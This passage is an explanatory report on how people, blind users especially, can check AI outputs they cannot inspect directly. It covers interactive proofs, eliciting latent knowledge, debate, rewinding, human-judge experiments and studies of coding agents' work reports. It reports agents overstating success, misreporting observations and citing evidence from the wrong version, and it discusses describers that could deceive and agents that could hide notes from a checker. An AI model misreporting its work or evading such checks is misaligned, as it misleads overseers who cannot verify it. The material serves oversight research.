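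A sighted person could still help check an interface after a blind user had checked it carefully by other means. One man in the Copilot study asked Copilot to check its own code, sent it screenshots of the interface and double-checked the code himself. He then showed the interface to a sighted colleague and adjusted it further based on their suggestions. His earlier checks probably saved the colleague time.

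Developers in general, not only blind ones, struggle to review large amounts of code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from AI agents. Just over half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Blind programmers probably fall behind sooner, because they can't skim a diff by eye. In the same survey, 56% of developers inspected diffs, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Developers who keep no such record may have little besides the agent's work report from which to learn which commands failed.

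## What a checker without direct access can establish in theory

A developer who has only an agent's report of its work and a blind user who has only a description both rely on answers that may be mistaken or dishonest. Computer scientists have worked out what someone in this position can still establish and under what conditions, and the simplest case is a game with two balls.

### The two-ball game

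A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. A friend with normal colour vision tells him that one is red and the other green. To test her, he holds up one ball in each hand, puts both behind his back, and swaps them only if a coin toss comes up heads. He then shows her the balls again and asks whether he swapped them.

The friend is right every time if the colours differ, but only half the time if the balls are the same, because she has to guess. A bluffer therefore passes *k* rounds with probability 1/2^*k*, about one in a thousand after 10 rounds and under one in a million after 20.

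The man must hold the balls himself, since a friend who did the swapping would always know the answer. He must also keep the coin tosses secret, because if she sees them she can give 20 right answers even if the balls are identical. A coin is better than choosing on a whim, because people fall into patterns that others can guess.

Twenty right answers are overwhelming evidence that the balls differ. They do not establish which ball is red, because the friend could have the two colour names reversed and still spot every swap. They do not even establish that the balls differ in colour, since she could be relying on a faint mark on one of them. The checker can conclude less from wrong answers, because the balls may be the same, the friend may be colour-blind too, or she may not be trying.

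Real describers make occasional mistakes, so a checker might require only 15 right answers out of 20. Someone who guesses would get at least 15 right about 2% of the time, and someone who is right in 90% of rounds would do so about 99% of the time.

### Interactive proofs

The game is a popular version of an idea that *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) made precise. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, who can do only a modest amount of computation, that a claim is true. The verifier tosses coins, asks questions, and accepts or rejects the claim. A prover who follows the rules almost always convinces the verifier of a true claim, and no prover can convince the verifier of a false one except with a tiny probability. The verifier has to trust the randomness of his own coin tosses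 but not the prover.

Their first example uses arithmetic instead of colour. If a whole number is not divisible by 7, dividing its square by 7 always leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4. Suppose a prover claims that 3 can never be the remainder. The verifier secretly picks such a number, squares it and flips a coin. If it lands heads, he multiplies the square by 3. He then sends the prover only the remainder after dividing by 7 and asks whether he multiplied. Plain squares leave 1, 2 or 4 and tripled squares leave 3, 5 or 6, so the prover can always tell. If she had falsely claimed that 2 can never be the remainder, the verifier would double the square instead of tripling it. Doubled squares also leave 1, 2 or 4, so she could only guess. Anyone can check the claim directly for 7, but for some numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to do so. The game lets a verifier check a claim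 that he could not work out himself.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson use the same method in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* to show that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier picks one network at random, shuffles the labels on the points of a copy, and asks the prover which network the copy came from. Without the shuffling, the prover could recognise the copy by its labels even if the two structures were the same.

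In *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, Goldwasser recalls that some mathematicians objected to calling this a "proof" because a proof is supposed to be something written down in a book. The difference matters for oversight because anyone can read a written proof later, but a record of the ball game convinces only someone who trusts that the man tossed his coins fairly and kept them secret.

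### The same game with two images

The following illustration adapts the game to an edited photograph. It does not come from any of the studies described earlier.

A blind woman asks an assistant to remove a bowl from a picture of a kitchen, and she keeps the original. A short script on her computer randomly chooses the original or the edited version, with equal probability, and copies it. In a new chat, she sends a describer the copy along with both versions, labelled A and B, and asks which one the copy matches. She does this 20 times.

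If the assistant returned the picture unchanged but reported that the bowl was gone, the describer can only guess and gets about half the answers right, so the game can expose a false report of success. For this to work, the script has to give the files neutral names, remove dates and other hidden data, and slightly crop, resize and recompress every picture by random amounts. These steps serve the same purpose as shuffling the labels on a network. Without them, software could match the files exactly even if the two versions looked the same.

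Twenty right answers would show that the versions differ, but not that the bowl was removed. The assistant might have turned it blue or damaged the table. The woman can learn more by sending one unlabeled picture at a time and asking whether it contains a bowl. If the describer says yes to every "before" copy and no to every "after" copy, its answers depend on the picture, not on her request, which it never received. But a describer that mistakes the remains of the bowl for a shadow could make that mistake every time. One intent on misleading her could use any visible difference to work out which version it had, then give whichever answer would mislead her.

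She also needs to run the script where the assistant cannot read it. This is harder if the assistant is an agent with access to her whole computer.

### When two checkers miss the same error

Asking a second describer is much quicker than playing 20 rounds, but its value depends on whether the two describers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses an error with probability *p*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p*². If their misses have a correlation of *r*, the probability is

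*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*).

The second term is the covariance of the two results. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each checker's result has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance is *r* times that. The table uses checkers that each miss 20% of errors.

| Correlation *r* | Both checkers miss an error | The second misses an error that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
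| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If the correlation between two checkers' misses is 0.5, a second checker that catches 80% of errors overall catches only 40% of those the first missed. A user who knew only the second app's overall accuracy would expect it to catch twice as many of those errors as it does.

Reducing the correlation between two checkers' misses can help as much as improving the checkers. If each misses 20% of errors, halving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the share of errors both miss from 12% to 8%. With the correlation still at 0.5, each checker would have to miss only 14% of errors to get the same result. This favours checking with a barcode, touch or a test run over using another model that looks at the same photo. The correlation can be negative if each checker is good at catching what the other misses, which may be the case when a blind reviewer listens to an audio description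 and a sighted reviewer watches the film.

To estimate the correlation between two checkers, someone needs a set of errors already identified by other means. The checkers' agreement is not enough, because they agree both when they are right and when they are wrong together. The formula also assumes that the overseer acts whenever either checker objects, and it leaves out the extra false alarms a second checker adds.

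### What known-answer questions can test

An overseer can test a single describer by asking questions whose answers the overseer already knows, as an EditScribe user did when he asked about a dog and a man before trusting the answer about a bowl. Right answers are evidence of competence at questions of that kind. A describer that gets 10% of such questions wrong has only a 12% chance of answering all 20 correctly in a 20-question test. If the questions that matter are harder, the test provides little evidence of how well the describer will answer them.

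Known-answer questions do not test honesty. A describer that sets out to mislead can pass any number of them by answering correctly whenever the overseer can check and lying the rest of the time.

Mixing test questions with real ones helps only if the describer cannot guess which are which, much as the colour-blind man has to hide his coin. The describer could often guess, because if the blind woman asks what is in her own kitchen, she obviously already knows the answer. A stronger method is to let the describer answer all the questions first, then check a random sample of the answers by other means. The blind woman could show a few of the pictures to her sister, for example.

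### Eliciting latent knowledge

A describer can fail in this way without intending to deceive, because ordinary training may produce one that tells people what they would believe anyway. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for people to follow. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video people would approve of. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake picture of it. People would see nothing wrong in the video, but the AI could hardly have predicted it without some internal representation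 of the tampering. The aim is to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that uses this internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- **The direct translator** converts the model's internal information about the vault into an answer in human terms.
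- **The human simulator** works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and gives that as the answer.

A describer that answers accurately and a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe, agree whenever the person is right. That covers every training case if the trainers make no mistakes, so questions with known answers can't distinguish the two. They disagree when the camera misleads the person, which is when the answer matters. If the trainers label some cases wrongly, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. In the kitchen example, a human simulator would say the bowl was gone, because the woman had asked for its removal and had no evidence that it was still there.

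Extra cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any proposal if they can construct a plausible case in which it fails. A method rejected this way is not guaranteed to work, but it may still work in most cases.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions to the ELK problem and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the model's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake. But a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random among those a person would find plausible. Another family required answers to change gradually as the situation changed.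 ARC replied that a model might store facts in a form where a tiny change, like inserting the word "not", reverses the meaning, so even truthful answers would change abruptly.

Experiments on real models are more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple statistical tools that read the models' internal activity could still usually recover the right answer. Cywiński and Ryd (2025) extracted a secret word from a model trained not to reveal it. In both cases the researchers had planted the falsehood or the secret, so they could tell whether their tools worked. Most users of a commercial app cannot examine the model's internals.

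The problem is milder for blind users than for some overseers of AI. Sighted people can label photographs, so a developer can train and test an image-description model on questions whose answers its blind users cannot check. If no available expert can evaluate an AI's research, nobody can write equivalent labels for it.

### Debate and hidden flaws

An overseer who cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge an argument about it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate the answer before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large code change. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a software library,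 and the coding AI cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now has to check only the version number, not the rest of the code.

In theory, a judge with little time can use a debate to reach correct verdicts on problems far too large for the judge to work through. The original result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that one of them argues for the truth. The judge must also be right about the final, narrow claim. Neither debater will raise an error that both miss, so correlated errors remain a problem.

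In 2020, Beth Barnes described a more specific weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem, which had arisen in experiments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime but does not find its factors. The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but loses because they cannot identify which one without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

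A 2024 version of debate avoids this by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the code change, the debaters would have to document how and why every part works, which would undo much of the saving.

In prover-estimator debate, first released in 2025, the prover breaks its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true, instead of finding the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last round. The prover's reward is proportional to the size of the error it correctly identifies.

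Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw it cannot locate.

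A true argument succeeds only if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10.

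The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so delicate arguments give a much weaker training signal. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so each level can have only a few. The protocol rejects a true argument if every workable version of it is unstable. This makes the method less useful but keeps it safe, because an honest estimator can still defeat unstable false arguments. For code, the prover would need to supply enough overlapping tests that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one.

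The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the earlier preprint's definition of stability. The guarantees also depend on training reaching a particular equilibrium between the two systems, which may not happen in practice.

### Restoring the model and asking again

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses rewinding instead of a truthful debater. An overseer can save an AI model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, which isn't possible with a person. The model has no memory of the first question.

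Suppose an AI reports that most of 10,000 customer comments are complaints. The conclusion depends on 10,000 small judgements, any of which a person could make. The model first works out its full list of judgements and the calculation based on them, but does not send it. The checker then asks about one entry at a time, restoring the model to that point before each question. The model has no access to the checker's other questions, so it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. The checker uses some answers to test whether the conclusion follows from the list, and compares a random sample of the listed judgements with a person's judgements of the same comments.

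Checking a small sample of the judgements behind a conclusion is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judgements change. A robust conclusion can be false only if more than that fraction of the recorded judgements are false. The chance that *s* random checks miss all the false judgements is less than (1 − ε)^*s*, which is under 5% for 60 checks when ε is 5%. In an experiment with an image classifier in place of the human judge, the checker typically consulted the classifier about 76 times, while doing the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million consultations.

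The method also uses no cryptography. Guan and colleagues count this as an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, and such assumptions face increasing scrutiny from AI. They cite recent AI-discovered results against one hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Requiring robustness rules out many important tasks, including one of the paper's own examples, in which an AI reads hundreds of pages of records to decide which laws a company has broken. A single email could settle that question, and a random sample would probably miss it. The task must also be a computation specified exactly in advance, and few requests to an AI assistant meet that condition.

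Some blind users in the spreadsheet study opened a fresh chat to repeat a question. This is a weak form of the method, and it misses any mistake the model makes consistently. The full protocol catches such mistakes only because the checker compares some entries with a reliable human judgement, so a blind user would need some entries that she or someone she trusts could check.

The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes anywhere the checker does not restore. For a coding agent, the checker would have to restore the whole virtual machine, including every file the agent had written. An agent with internet access could also leave notes on somebody else's server, where the checker could not erase them.

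## Experiments with judges who cannot read the source

The theory of debate assumes that the advisers are skilled and that the judge can at least settle the narrow question left at the end. To test how well real judges do, researchers have hidden a text from them and let them learn about it only from advisers who can read it. A sighted judge is then in roughly the same position as a blind person relying on someone's description of a photograph.

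### One adviser or two

The experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. The judge received a question about a story and two possible answers, one of them right. General knowledge hardly helped because the stories were invented, and in 91% of debates the judge's initial confidence in each answer was within five percentage points of 50%.

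In a debate, two people who have read the story defend opposite answers, so one of them has to argue for a false one. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns. Each turn is limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations. The software highlights verbatim quotations from the story, so the judge knows they are genuine. After each round, the judge can ask questions and states how likely each answer is. The judge then either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round.

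The comparison condition, called consultancy, has a single adviser, who is randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The adviser gets twice as much space per turn, so the judge can receive as much text as in a debate. The test is deliberately harsh, imitating a model that has learned to sound right to people who cannot check its answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with AI advisers. GPT-4 Turbo drafted each argument 16 times and submitted the most persuasive draft. The judges included both people and language models. The models in both studies are long out of date, so the figures below are historical.

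| Advisers and judges | No adviser | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human advisers, human judges | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 advisers, human judges | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo advisers, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo advisers, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

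With skilled human advisers, debate gave judges a ten-point advantage, although the judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and colleagues estimate that someone who had read the whole story would score about 92.5%.

Debate showed no such advantage in a 2023 test with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but 74% if it defended the right one. When human advisers defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

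*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine sets of questions, with AI models as both advisers and judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser throughout. When they could not see the text, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than without help. This exception fits Irving and Askell's idea, cited in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

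In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, every judge, even the weak ones, did best by reading the text directly. If a blind user's screen reader can reach the original text and she has time to listen to it, she should therefore do that before asking two apps to debate it.

### What a confirmed quotation proves

Khan and colleagues consider the confirmed quotations essential because, without them, an adviser defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it. In their tests, AI judges did worse when advisers could argue but not quote. The judges did best when they received only quotations, because arguments gave the dishonest side more opportunity to persuade them.

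A blind user gets something similar to a confirmed quotation when she hears an error message in the terminal or the value of a spreadsheet cell, because ordinary software retrieves the exact text without a language model rewording it. A photograph has fewer details that can be checked this way. A barcode scan can confirm what a packet contains, but no word-for-word match can confirm that somebody in a picture looks tired.

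A genuine quotation can still mislead if the adviser leaves out the next sentence. Such omissions were the main weakness of using a single adviser. Khan and colleagues reviewed every wrong human judgement and found that in 74% of those involving one adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. The figure for Michael and colleagues' human advisers was 52%. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they could not tell whether the adviser was hiding it or it did not exist.

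In a debate, one debater can quote a sentence that the other left out. Letting human judges ask questions during debates did not improve their accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment. When these judges were wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. This suggests that a second describer who knows what to look for helps more than further questions from someone who does not. However, the app errors that blind users face are mostly mistakes rather than attempts to deceive, so their questions may work better than the judges' did.

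### Advisers who are usually right

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. But the adviser in such an experiment is assigned at random to lie or tell the truth, while an image description app is designed to be accurate and usually is. This changes how useful a doubtful listener's judgement is.

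Suppose an adviser is right in a fraction *q* of cases. The judge reaches the right answer in a fraction *a* of those cases and in a fraction *b* of the cases where the adviser is wrong. The judge's overall accuracy is then

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Michael and colleagues' judges resisted dishonest human advisers 60% of the time, so *b* is 0.6. With *q* at one half, their overall accuracy of 74% implies that *a* is about 0.88. If the same judges met an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would score about 85%. They would score 90% by believing everything, but they would never catch an error. Real judges would probably become less suspicious of such an adviser, so the 85% is only an illustration.

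*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues against relying on judge accuracy, because that measure depends on assumptions about how often the adviser argues for the wrong answer. It proposes measuring how much better an adviser does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. A method that rewards honest advisers no more than dishonest ones gives the overseer little protection, even if most advisers happen to be right.

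Kenton and colleagues also let the advisers choose which answer to defend, and the advisers chose correctly on 88% of the questions about hidden texts. A single adviser was about as convincing to judges when its answer was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the original choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Whether an opponent is worth adding depends on the stakes. A blind cook might accept a few false alarms about allergens, but probably not about the colour of a plate.

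In the experiment closest to a blind user's situation, the judges were people and their adviser had not been told to mislead them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time." Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. Reading the arguments did not improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

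In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check the model's answers by searching online. After searching, people became more confident in both right and wrong answers. Checking can therefore make an overseer more confident without making her more accurate, as agreement between chats did for some of the blind spreadsheet users.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and co-authors in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the original success may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. Blind users benefit from prior knowledge in the same way. This benefit shrinks as models can answer more of the questions that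 people can, although a model still lacks information such as what somebody keeps in her cupboard.

### Experiments with newer models

Later studies mostly use judges who lack knowledge rather than access to a text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. The advisers, both GPT-4o, could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but changed little with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

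That overall change was small because a single adviser persuaded many judges both when it was correct and when it was wrong, and the effects largely offset each other. When judges started out wrong and the adviser argued against them, 74.7% switched to the right answer. When judges started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% stayed right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large study. It included 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. A single adviser produced no gain (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

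Debate corrected some false beliefs, but it did not make these judges reliable. Their starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. The percentages also imply that the main debate condition had only about 92 judges, so their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

Judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy less well here than in the experiments with hidden texts. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 94% of the time when they read a finished debate and were at least 75% confident. Carro and colleagues' judges were right 74% of the time at the same threshold. The confirmed quotations may explain some of the difference, but the questions, judges and models also differed.

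Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority tended to defer to the majority even when the minority was right. Adding more copies of a model is therefore a poor substitute for adding a different kind of checker.

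In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge had access to all the information. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. No model had to defend an answer it considered false. Adding the critic helped in three of the five model pairs tested and made no difference in the other two.

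Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of taking its word. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. With only five pairs, these conditions are a plausible explanation more than an established rule. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so a single critique was enough.

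A second app easily meets the first condition for a blind user on visual questions, because it can process a picture she can't see. The second condition is harder to meet. If an app objects that a chart's legend is cut off, she may have to ask a third describer to check the objection. An objection that a total is wrong is more useful, because she can recalculate the total herself.

### Where the comparison with blind users fails

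When researchers assign two debaters to opposite sides, the judge always hears an argument for the right answer. Blind users rarely have that advantage. If an app calls a can of Coca-Cola "Diet Coke," the user does not hear "Coca-Cola" as an alternative. She might ask a second app, but both may misread the label in the same way. Debates with assigned sides cannot measure such correlated errors, because researchers who know the right answer assign one debater to defend it.

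Using only natural disagreements does not solve this problem. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two expert models answer each question independently and keeps only the questions on which they differ. This is closer to a blind user consulting two apps. But it leaves out every question on which both models make the same mistake, which is the kind of mistake that neither app would reveal.

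In other ways the judges had a harder task than blind users do. Half of the single advisers were trying to mislead them, and the judges couldn't touch the object, call a relative or draw on years of experience with a tool. They also had to choose between two complete answers, whereas a blind user can often act on part of a description and leave the doubtful part for later.

The experiments therefore support blind users' existing habits of seeking a second account that might contradict the first and establishing a few facts that no describer can reword. They provide less evidence about how many ordinary, unintended errors these habits would catch. An experiment could measure this by giving blind users an app with its normal error rate and counting the errors they catch with and without a second app whose task is to find fault with the first.

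### Summaries of summaries

A book is too long for most judges to read before rating a summary of it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this problem by dividing the task. Their model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, summarised short sections of a novel, then summarised those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could supervise and rate the work quickly without reading the entire book. About 5% of the model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. Current models summarise far better, but the method is still a clear example of people overseeing work through shorter accounts of its parts.

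Errors can pass upward through such a system. Suppose a section of a detective novel says that the gardener left the house before the murder, but its summary says that he left afterwards. A person who compares the two can catch the mistake. A reviewer one level higher sees only the section summaries, so a higher-level summary that repeats the error matches them and passes the check.

Even a low error rate adds up. If each of 100 section summaries independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Many of these mistakes will disappear because the higher summaries leave them out, but those that remain will be about things the model prioritized.

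Omissions also accumulate. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each of three rounds of summarising, it has a 73% chance of reaching the final version. A detail whose importance becomes clear only later is at greater risk, because a model summarising an early chapter in isolation lacks the later text that shows why the detail matters. An audio describer who has seen the whole film does not have this limitation.

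A reviewer can catch some of these errors by sampling in both directions. The reviewer can trace a statement from the final summary down to the original passage to check whether the statement is true, and follow a random passage up through the summaries to see what they have dropped. Both methods require the system to keep the intermediate summaries and record which passage each one came from.

### Testing the overseer's understanding

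A judge can pick the right answer about a story after seeing 3.5% of it and still understand very little of the story. This is an advantage if the aim is to reach a correct verdict with little reading. Bodkin and colleagues want to hold people who develop AI to a different standard through comprehension audits, in which those responsible for a piece of AI-made research must show that they understand it.

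An independent auditor would choose an important experiment, component or change and study it before telling the team. The team would then get short notice of a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, similar to the oral defence of a thesis. Team members could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. They would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and know the results well. No one person would have to know everything, and nobody would have to explain neural network behaviour that the whole field doesn't understand.

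The auditor would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. The team could appeal. To reduce the temptation to cheat, a fail would not count against individuals in performance reviews.

The auditors would examine only a sample of projects. If they pick projects at random and a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, they need 90 audits for the same chance. The method is therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a single project that nobody understands.

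Bodkin and colleagues offer some evidence that reviewers' attention is falling. They studied code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. For changes with no sign of AI use, the share that a second person reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and June 2026. But human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early 2024 level for these changes, and to 36% for changes made with AI. Some of the fall may be harmless, since longer code is not always harder to review, but reviews can become much less thorough even when the review rate holds steady.

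Passing an audit would not prove that the work is correct. A team could understand a flawed experiment well, or have learned a convincing but false explanation from the AI that designed it. The main protection is the auditors' own study of the code and results, so they would need enough time and expertise to find errors the team missed. A blind programmer could take such an audit on nearly equal terms with sighted colleagues, since most of it consists of spoken questions about how something works.

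No leading AI company has tried the proposal yet, and there is no documented case of one using debate or another scalable oversight protocol in production.

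## How accurate coding agents' reports of their own work are

Reviewers who comment less on each code change probably rely more on the agent's own report of it. In 2026, several research groups measured how accurate these reports are, usually by comparing them with a record of what the agent did.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces its study with a recorded session in which a developer was getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine for creating the tables and reported that they would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. After the developer objected, the agent re-examined the routine and found that it discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment. A diff would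 have confirmed that the agent had made the edit, but the developer learned only by running the program that the edit did not solve the problem.

### How many reports contain a false claim

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. They took one complete report from each session, except for 33 that had none. They then excluded 16 reports as outside the study's scope and another 16 they could not decide about, which left 435. One author labeled each report by comparing it with the earlier conversation and the record of the agent's actions, and a second author verified the labels.

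They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish. For example, an agent successfully tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. In the real program, the plugin hung. They do not call a claim unfaithful just because it was not tested, and they leave a claim unresolved if they lack the evidence to judge it.

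By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. Sampling error alone is about 4.5 percentage points either way. The true share in these reports could be higher, because unresolved claims never counted as unfaithful.

Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. Taking one report per session made each report from a long session less likely to be selected. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, and all worked in public repositories. Sessions whose results a developer abandoned may have left no log, so some of the worst failures may be missing.

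### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues sorted the errors into types using a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them.

| Type of claim | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but had sent the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
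| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. Overstated success is probably overrepresented here, because a user soon notices that a feature doesn't work but may never question a wrong explanation if the program runs. Blind users likewise had no reason to check descriptions that sounded plausible.

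Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent reported that a fix was running on the live service and that the service was healthy. The health check was real, but it was done on the previous version. A developer who asked for evidence might have accepted that health check, so it also matters which version the evidence comes from.

After a user objected, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took very long. The recorded minutes exclude the time between the agent's output and the user's next message, when developers do most of their reading and testing. That part could well take a blind developer the longest. But the minutes also include some time the agent spent finishing work it should have done in the first place.

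### What other studies counted

Four other studies measured inaccurate reporting in different ways. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for problems that developers had objected to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected complaints about agents from Reddit. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to review sets of files and checked which files the agents had opened.

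| Study | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Problems involving an inaccurate self-report | 16,118 problems developers objected to | 22.58% |
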